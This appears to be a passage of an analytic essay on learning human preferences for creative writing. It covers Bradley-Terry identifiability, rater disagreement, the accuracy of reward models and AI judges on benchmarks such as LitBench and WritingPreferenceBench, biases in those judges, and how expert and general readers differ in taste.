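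Fitting the model still produces scores. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, they are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it has the highest Borda count, or average win rate, at 64% compared with 60% for A. B's average is higher because it beats C so often.

This ranking also depends on how developers collected the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitted Bradley-Terry model is the one closest to the observed choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. If raters compared A with B twice as often as they compared the other pairs, A would come first.

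Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with almost the same percentages in which no rater is inattentive. Raters with different values choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A has the highest mean value, but B again gets the highest score. A developer couldn't tell from such data whether the raters had missed something or wanted different things.

Passing the loop test doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. The four-story example passes it. Raters may also share a habit, such as a liking for familiar phrasing, that gives a story the same advantage against every rival. Their judgments would still pass the test, because the advantage becomes part of the story's score. If the advantage is large enough, a dull but familiar story will rank above a better, stranger one.

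### Value, attention and habit

Could a cleverer method separate what raters value from what they notice and what they do by habit? Xing proves that choices alone don't contain enough information. Pick any values for the stories and any levels of attention, and set

default = observed log-odds − attention × difference in value

The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. The same log-odds could arise if A is better by 0.4 with attention at 1, if A is better by 4 with attention at 0.1, or if B is better by 1 with attention at 1 and a habit adds 1.4 in A's favour.

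Once defaults are ruled out, we can tell from the majority which of two stories is better, as long as raters pay some attention. We still can't tell how much better it is, because a larger gap in value combined with less attention can produce the same split in votes.

Xing looked for uncancelled loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. After excluding ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave about 2.5% unexplained on average, and the probability of it leaving at least 4.2% was less than 1%. Counting each tie as half a win weakened the evidence, raising that probability to 6%.

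The votes therefore fit a single scale quite well but not perfectly. They also combine many people and many questions, which could create loops even if every rater paid attention. For creative prompts, the share was 4.1% against an expected 2.9%, but there were too few votes to be sure. Because the scores are for whole chatbots, the study provides little evidence about whether one scale can rank individual stories.

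### Groups that leave no trace

Developers can't discover raters' different tastes from patterns in a dataset, however large, if each rater makes only one comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose each rater's score for a story is a weighted sum of its features, such as humour and sadness, and half the raters have exactly the opposite weights from the other half. Whatever advantage story A has over story B in one half, B has over A in the other, so every pair of stories splits 50–50, however strong the weights are. Raters with no preference would also split 50–50, so even data from infinitely many raters couldn't distinguish strong, opposing tastes from indifference.

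Their remedy is to ask each rater for a favourite among three options, which can distinguish a divided population from a uniform one even when their pairwise choices are identical. If everyone in the four-story example chooses among A, B and D, group 1 picks A, group 2 picks B, and group 3, which dislikes both, picks D, so each story gets a third of the choices. If all readers instead shared the scores that fit the pairwise choices, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options would give D half of the choices and A and B a quarter each.

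The general proof assumes that the stories vary enough in their features, that a rater's taste doesn't affect which stories they see, and that value is a weighted sum of features. Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exactly opposed. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, but models that had the group labels reached 76% and 77%. Many varied comparisons from each rater would also reveal individual tastes, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features.

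Anonymous choices also don't show whether opposed groups exist at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split is equally compatible with noisy raters, two groups with fixed and opposing preferences, and raters with no preference who are forced to choose. Since the data look the same in all three cases, no statistical test can tell them apart.

Asking the same rater twice supplies part of the missing information. If we score a choice of D as +1 and a choice of A as −1, then

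variance of stable preferences = 2 × (disagreement between two raters − one rater's disagreement with themselves)

In the four-story example, two random readers disagree about D and A 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3). Readers with fixed tastes never contradict themselves, so the variance is 0.89. If every reader instead chose D two times in three, each would also contradict themselves 44% of the time, and the variance would be zero.

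Repeated judgments still can't identify readers who have no preference, because a reader who picks at random looks the same as one who wavers between two real opinions. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people decline to choose solves this problem, but that developers need both repeated judgments and the option to decline for a full picture of preferences. They assume that people with no preference choose each option half the time when forced to pick. If the wording or layout makes these people favor one option, forced choices are even less informative.

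### Does more data average the problem away?

The answer depends on what causes the error.

| Source of error | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in who answered | Shrinks | More comparisons |
| Independent noise, alike for every story | Averages out | More comparisons |
| Few comparisons linking some stories to the rest | Shrinks if the new comparisons link them | Better choice of pairs |
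| Lost strength of feeling | Stays | Ratings or information about each rater |
| Choice of rivals | Stays | Deciding which rivals should count |
| Uneven attention | Stays | More time or help for raters |
| Shared habits | Stays | Different presentation or different raters |
| Unseen groups | Stays | Three-way choices or many choices per rater |

Ordinary sampling error shrinks as the number of choices grows. If D's true chance of beating A is two thirds, 100 independent choices give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 give one of about half a point. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by mean value if each judgment is a story's mean value plus an independent error, and the errors follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every story. Rater fatigue might come close to meeting these conditions,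 but a love of puns doesn't, because it affects only the stories with puns.

Pukdee and colleagues find that learning speed depends on how decisive the choices are and how well the comparisons connect the items. A thousand extra comparisons among ghost stories would do little to rank them against love stories if raters rarely compared the two.

Low attention increases the amount of data a developer needs, even when it does no other harm. Suppose two stories differ in value by 1, and a developer wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Under Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 choices if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of choices is enough. These figures assume that raters have no defaults and that the developer knows the level of attention, so real projects would need more choices.

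Recording how long raters take might help to separate close pairs from obscure ones. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The size of the difference was almost impossible to infer from their choices, but it showed in their response times, which averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Reading times for stories would be harder to interpret, since they also depend on the story's length and the rater's reading speed.

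In general, no number of pairwise choices is enough to determine how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations of readers who all value story A at 0. In the first, half value story B at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, but readers choose it exactly half the time in both. Any method that receives only the choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who choose noisily.

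Numerical ratings could supply the information that choices leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if readers report their values as numbers, fitting those numbers by least squares recovers each story's mean value. But all readers would have to use the scale the same way, and some of the PRISM raters didn't even use it consistently themselves. More ratings would average out that inconsistency, but they wouldn't correct for a group of readers who habitually give every story they like a 10.

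## How well do reward models and AI judges predict human taste in writing?

Researchers usually test a reward model or an AI judge on pairs of texts that people have compared, and count how often it picks the text people chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The best possible score is usually well below 100%, because readers disagree.

Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, and a predictor has to guess the choice of one reader picked at random. If it answers A with probability q, its chance of being right is

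0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

If 70% of readers prefer text A to text B, a predictor that sees only the texts does best by choosing A every time, which makes it right 70% of the time. In general, if a share p of readers prefers the more popular text in a pair, such a predictor can't be right more often than p on that pair, and its accuracy over a whole test can't exceed the average of p. It could do better only by knowing something about the individual reader.

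Many tests count the majority verdict of a few raters as the right answer. This raises the highest accuracy a reward model or AI judge can reach, because a majority verdict is easier to predict than one person's.

| Share who prefer the more popular text | Ceiling for one reader's verdict | Ceiling for the majority of three readers | How often two readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 52% |
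| 70% | 70% | 78% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 82% |

If readers split 70–30 between two stories, a reader who gives their own opinion will match another reader 58% of the time. A model that has learned which story is more popular would match a reader 70% of the time, even if its taste is no better than anyone else's.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling from how often raters agree. Two readers agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1/2 + (2p − 1)²/2. Averaging over pairs and rearranging gives

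ceiling ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × √(2 × agreement − 1)

In one group of readers who compared literary excerpts for Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers agreed with each other about 54% of the time. At that rate of agreement, no model could have predicted more than about 64% of such readers' individual choices from the texts alone. The best possible model would reach that limit if every pair of excerpts divided readers in the same proportion.

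### Predicting votes on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote on them. It treats the story with more votes as the better one.

Raw vote counts would mislead a model, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They also kept a pair only if the newer story had more votes, since an older story may be ahead just because it has had more time to collect them. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until that share was about half. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

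The filters made a large difference. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length rule, reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Filtering the training data would raise scores somewhat in any case, because the researchers built the test with the same filters, but a much larger dataset still didn't make up for the biases in it.

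With the filtered data, the best reward models agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. These included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a generative reward model, which writes "A" or "B" instead of producing a score. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and two small open models scored just under 60%. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so training on this crowd's votes helped more than general ability did.

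The 73% may not reflect the judge's own taste, because a judge can predict a crowd's votes without sharing its taste. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Three of the six asked which story would get more votes on Reddit. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, and they found many of the losing stories dry or confusing.

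The timing rule stops a story from winning merely because it came first, but it doesn't remove herding, because a newer story can still win through lucky early votes. How much this matters depends partly on how soon voters can see the scores, but Reddit also shows high-scoring comments first, which would affect voting even if the scores were hidden. Stories on this forum are comments, and Glenski and Weninger found an average loss of 37% after one random down-vote, which is larger than the 25% gap LitBench requires.

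Such luck mostly adds noise, which lowers the highest score a reward model can reach on the test. Herding toward particular kinds of story is a bigger problem, because a reward model that learns the pattern will score higher.

Readers who see no votes provide a better test of whether a reward model predicts taste. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then took the stories that their reward model scored highest and lowest. Forty-six crowd workers compared these, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting their choices.

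The reward model had therefore learned something that carries over to new readers and to AI-written stories. But the effect is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 attempts. The stories may have been so alike that readers often disagreed about which was better, in which case 57% could be close to the highest achievable rate. Or the model's scores may be less accurate for stories unlike those on Reddit. Knowing how often the crowd workers agreed with each other would help distinguish these explanations.

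### Writing without obvious mistakes

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether reward models can judge writing once obvious mistakes are gone. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative and fit to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts weren't too different in length.

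Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors rather than recognise creativity or style. In their abstract, they contrast these results with 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models that write out their reasoning first, but the results for individual models are more mixed.

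| Reward model | How it answers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

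The 81.8% is the best model's score in English. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the better of these only matched RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model. Random guessing would rarely score above 53% on 1,200 pairs, so RM-Mistral-7B had clearly learned something about which texts people prefer.

The low average for ordinary models also needs some caution. One of the four, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results match those of Skywork-Gemma in seven of the eight genres, including 33.9% on fiction and 21.7% on scripts. Two different models would almost never have so many identical scores, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the average to 54.7%, which is still poor.

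Ying and colleagues also emphasise that the same model can do well in one genre and terribly in another. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. If so, AceMath got 2 of the 11 right, and with 21 models and eight genres, some scores that extreme will occur by luck. The test also covers résumés, meeting minutes and product manuals, so its overall average reflects more than literary taste.

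How the pairs were chosen affects the highest accuracy a model can reach. When three raters give no ties, at least two must agree, so the agreement rule excludes little except ties. If the population splits 60–40, a panel of three will favour the less popular text 35% of the time, and a perfect model of popular taste would get those pairs wrong. The minimum gap in scores should remove some of these pairs, but not all of them. Length isn't fully matched either. The preferred English texts have a standard deviation in length of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones, so many pairs must contain texts of quite different lengths.

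Some of the gap between 78% on LitBench and 52.7% here may come from the models' training data. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on the same kind of votes they tested them on, whereas Ying and colleagues tested existing models trained on other people's judgments of other material. The gap therefore doesn't show that Reddit stories are easier to judge.

### Does it help to reason first?

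Results on the two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether a model should explain its reasons before it gives a verdict. The best reward model on WritingPreferenceBench does, but on LitBench, training generative reward models to write an explanation first lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%.

LitBench offers the cleaner comparison because Fein and colleagues trained models on the same story pairs with and without explanations. The explanations came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge. The reward models may have learned to imitate reasons that sounded sensible but had little to do with why people voted.

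Something other than reasoning may explain the 81.8% accuracy of the best reward model on WritingPreferenceBench. The other two reward models that reason did much worse, and the reward models differ in other ways too. Among the AI judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without explicit reasoning.

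The kind of label could also matter. WritingPreferenceBench's raters followed written guidelines, which a model might be able to apply step by step, whereas Reddit users could vote for a story because it made them laugh, without having to explain why it did.

### Judges that change their minds

Newer judges haven't done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, one of them both with and without reasoning. Average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it.

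Many of these judges were sensitive to the order of the texts. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the text in the same position both times. GPT-4o-mini did so on 79% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%, GPT-5.2 on 46% and Kimi K2.6 on 11%.

A judge that always picks the first text gets one of the two presentations right, so such pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%. One can remove their effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 58.4% of presentations overall, and

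0.62 × 50% + 0.38 × 72% ≈ 58.4%

so it was right about 72% of the time when it stuck to one text. The same calculation gives only 55% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi's verdicts were stable without being especially accurate. For DeepSeek, a changed answer was a useful warning, and a developer could treat such pairs as having no verdict instead of choosing one order and trusting the result.

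Example stories may help judges more than rubrics do. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a judge rate stories against a reference story. Its ratings put pairs of stories in the same order as human assessments 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails when every candidate is far worse than the reference, because all of them get the same low mark. The choice of reference also reflects someone's taste, as does the choice of weights in a rubric.

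### Do judges favour AI writing?

An AI judge can be consistent and still prefer a kind of writing that people don't. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) found that experts rated human stories 1.25 points higher than AI stories on a five-point scale. Non-experts rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher, and AI judges rated them 1.85 points higher. The experts correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a story 94% of the time, so dislike of AI may have affected their ratings. But non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still favoured the AI stories.

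Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. A group of 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written each story.

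| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories about equally, with AI stories significantly ahead only on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge rated AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. For overall creativity, though, the judge's gap was about the same as people's (0.10 points versus 0.11), and was significant only because the judge's scores hardly vary. The gap in novelty is better evidence of bias, at 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for people.

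Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but a preference for the style that AI models share is a better description because Llama wrote none of the stories. The judge's creativity scores correlated most closely with its scores for elaboration, while people's creativity scores correlated more closely with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise and value.

The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity. That would make it useless for post-training, however good its taste, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for all its stories.

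On the human-written stories, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with people's of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These correlations are low partly because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. If these raters agreed as little as the graduate students who judged Persian texts, where a single rater's reliability was 0.16, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.30. Even a perfect predictor of the group's taste would then have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.55 (√0.30) with the averages. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and those who read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the human and AI stories more alike.

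### A preference for reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by AI models trained to reason with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories, 40 by GPT-5 and GPT-4o and 20 by DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. AI judges scored each story on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and their scores favored the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs.

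Those two figures don't prove bias by themselves, because if every pair had split 55–45 in favour of the reasoning model, a perfect predictor would have chosen it all 60 times. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence of bias. The students gave R1 only 42.9% of their votes, which is compatible with an even split, but the judges put it ahead in 95% of the pairs. The judges agreed with people on overall preference in those pairs only 30% of the time.

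Two students agreed on which story was better just 51.9% of the time. The formula above implies that a predictor that sees only the texts could match at most about 60% of such readers' choices. Choosing the reasoning model's story almost every time matches about 55%. The judges would therefore seem close to the best possible if measured by accuracy alone, even though they barely distinguish one pair of stories from another.

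The researchers had first tested the judges on an older set of stories, where their scores correlated at 0.644 with average human ratings. Those stories varied much more in quality. A judge that can tell weak stories from good ones may not help much in choosing between two good ones, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that crowds are also least reliable when choosing between good options.

Sentence length explains some of the preference. The judges gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so the judges must have responded to something else as well.

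### Is it a taste for the predictable?

AI judges may simply prefer familiar writing. Researchers often measure familiarity by typicality, which is how predictable a text is to a language model. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge tended to score stories that were less predictable to it lower on all 11 qualities. The link was moderate for novelty and originality, and weak for surprise and creativity. People's ratings showed the same tendency, but weakly. The study of psychological depth found the opposite pattern, where the favoured reasoning models wrote stories that were less predictable to one of the judges.

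If post-training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model favor predictable writing when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, seeing each pair in both orders.

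Post-training made the models' writing more predictable but changed their judging much less. OLMo-2's stories became 7 to 9% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) to a model from the other family, and Zephyr's became 24 to 25% less surprising. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, none of their preferences for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate. The data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability, and up to 2.7 points on an average pair.

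OLMo-2 already slightly favored predictable text before post-training, by 2 or 3 points on an average pair, so a judge can have this preference without learning it in post-training. But the study covers only ten prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the judges that leading developers can use. Each pair also contained stories from different stages of training, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a general preference for the later models' writing.

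Nik Khah and Bahreini found a more obvious problem with the word "creative". As a basic check, they showed each judge a story beside the same words in random order. They considered a judge usable only if it preferred the real story at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before post-training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after imitating example answers | 47% | 97% |
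| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr before post-training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO, final version | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed the scrambled-text check when asked which text was more creative, but passed when asked which was better. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever text came first. Zephyr's first trained version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The same judges gave more varied answers on real pairs, which contain no scrambled text. Still, a developer who wants to reward creativity should run this quick check before relying on the word "creative" in a prompt.

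Training also strengthened some familiar biases. When asked about creativity, the final judges in both families favoured longer stories more than the untrained ones did, and their answers depended more on the order of the texts. But when the question was which story was better, training shifted OLMo-2's preference towards shorter stories. A length correction that improves answers to one question could therefore worsen answers to another.

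Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in how predictable they were. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story had no clear effect. Making its word choice more random made the stories less predictable, but also made some of them incoherent. One treats a river's absence from a map as strange, even though the river hasn't existed for centuries. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable one better in six. An AI judge with the same preference wouldn't necessarily be biased, since some of the less predictable stories made no sense.

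## Does it matter whose judgments the model is trained on?

Two groups of people can read the same pairs of texts and prefer opposite ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose readers agreed so little about literary excerpts, designed their experiment to compare such groups and registered their hypotheses in advance. They paid 28 writers from American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the excerpt's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

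This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt on the same content. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, without knowing which excerpt was AI-generated. No writer judged their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain. The trained writers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

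The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so

odds ratio = (odds of choosing the AI excerpt) / (odds of choosing the human excerpt)

An odds ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human text, and one above 1 means they preferred the AI text. Because a reader must choose one excerpt or the other, the odds of choosing the human text are the reciprocal of the odds of choosing the AI text, and the ratio of the two is the square of the AI text's odds. General readers chose the AI text 57.4% of the time, which gives odds of 1.35 and a ratio of 1.82. Squaring the odds makes the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but on quality these readers chose the human excerpt less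 than three times as often as the AI one.

Still, the groups disagreed about whether the human or AI excerpts were better, so a reward model's target would depend on which readers were hired. The pooled judgments would favour the human excerpts on average only if trained readers supplied more than about a quarter of the judgments. In the experiment they supplied 3 of every 22, and at that ratio the AI excerpts win narrowly, with 53%.

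### Noise or variety?

The general readers agreed with each other much less than the trained readers did (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41), but that doesn't mean they were guessing. They made 2,850 quality judgments of these pairs, and if they had been guessing, the share favoring the AI text would almost always have fallen between 48% and 52%.

Besides a mild liking for AI text, general readers had some common taste in particular excerpts, although this shared taste was weak in any one person. If the share choosing the AI excerpt had been 57% on every pair, kappa would have been close to zero. For kappa to reach 0.08, that share must have varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of roughly 12 to 14 percentage points.

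Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to diverse tastes. They screened for carelessness by asking people to explain each choice in writing and excluding those who rushed or used AI to write the explanation, but a careful reader may still have no settled preference.

If general readers' tastes did vary, the readers don't seem to have divided into one camp that always likes AI writing and another that never does. Each reader judged about nine pairs for quality. If the camps were fixed, each reader would give the same answer every time, and the uncertainty in the group's average would be about three times what it would be if every answer were independent. The reported uncertainty is only about 15% larger than it would be with independent answers. Readers could still have steady tastes in humour or sentence length that don't depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the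 text, but only repeat judgments would show that.

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about eight general readers' ratings would be as consistent as one trained reader's ratings, but it would still reflect the taste of general readers, which differs from that of trained readers.

### A text that both groups preferred

The disagreement about direction disappeared when the AI text came from fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. Each training example paired a summary of a passage with the passage itself, so the model learned to turn a summary into that author's prose. The training data left out the passage that the human writers had imitated.

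| AI text | Readers | Chose the AI text for quality | Odds ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 27% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | 57% | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 58% | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 70% | 5.42 | 0.12 |

Both groups now preferred the AI text, general readers by a wider margin. General readers had earlier chosen the usual AI style over the human imitations, but this doesn't show that they wanted that style, because a preference comparison only ranks the texts on offer. When the researchers offered something else, these readers liked it more.

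This fine-tuning used published books by admired authors and no reader ratings. The choice of books already reflected the judgments of editors, prize juries and the doctoral students who helped choose the authors. Expert taste can therefore shape a model through the texts it imitates as well as through a reward.

The trained readers may have changed their verdict because fine-tuning removed the signs of AI writing. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompting, trained readers were much less likely to choose text that the detector rated as likely to be AI-written, while general readers didn't penalise it. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between the detector's ratings and trained readers' choices. These readers may have disliked other features of the prose, or they may have recognised it as AI-written and marked it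 down for that.

The evidence for the reversal is limited. The researchers compared one fine-tuned excerpt per author with three human ones, so all the results come from 30 AI excerpts, and GPT-4o had corrected their grammar and logical slips. The models had also trained on whole books, while the writers received 20 passages. Results varied by author, with the AI text winning 93% of quality judgments for Cheryl Strayed but only 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro when both groups were pooled.

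### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper published in January, reports what readers wrote about their choices. It uses the same 28 writers, so it isn't an independent replication. It has fewer general readers (131) and counts majority votes instead of single judgments. Trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, and the AI text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The first figure is higher than the 73% of single judgments mainly because a majority vote among three readers turns a 73% preference into about 82%.

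General readers mostly praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. The rating form may have encouraged this, since it told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. Trained readers saw the same form but wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and what the characters' behaviour revealed. They often picked out the same details independently. For example, two criticised one imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining a class difference that the scene had already made obvious.

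One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for long sentences. A model trained on that complaint would become worse at imitating him, though it might please more people.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and revealed which texts came from AI. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Others said they no longer trusted their own judgment. The interviews were likely to cause such doubts, because the researchers had sent each writer ten pairs in which a judge preferred AI to the writer's own work, and five in which the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. Even so, the first writer's account is useful evidence that people with trained taste don't always apply it when comparing many short excerpts.

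### Two profiles of reader

Studies of AI fiction often contradict each other. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. They combined five datasets, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students comparing film synopses preferred the AI text 58% of the time, while literature students preferred it 23% of the time. Critics comparing the novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4 preferred the AI text 13% of the time, and experts comparing stories from *The New Yorker* with AI stories preferred the AI stories 2% of the time.

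Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes in mood and how predictable the text was to a language model. For each reader, they trained a small model to use the differences in these features to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then sorted the readers into two clusters based on how much each feature contributed to the predictions, without using any information about expertise.

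Most lay readers fell into one cluster, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most critics and professional writers fell into the other, where topic variety, sentence rhythm and shifts in feeling mattered more. Literature students were split between the two. Marco and colleagues call the first group "surface-focused", but its members didn't simply want plain prose, since the AI synopses they often favoured had longer sentences and a richer vocabulary than the human ones, even though they scored as easier to read.

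Readers and texts changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. The business students compared a small language model with average writers, while the critics compared GPT-4 with a professional novelist. AI would probably have done worse in the second comparison whoever judged it. The clusters may also partly reflect the datasets, because a feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories that reader saw. The expert profile depends heavily on two datasets with 13 readers between them. The experiment with 516 general readers is better evidence that readers matter, because both groups judged the same pairs.

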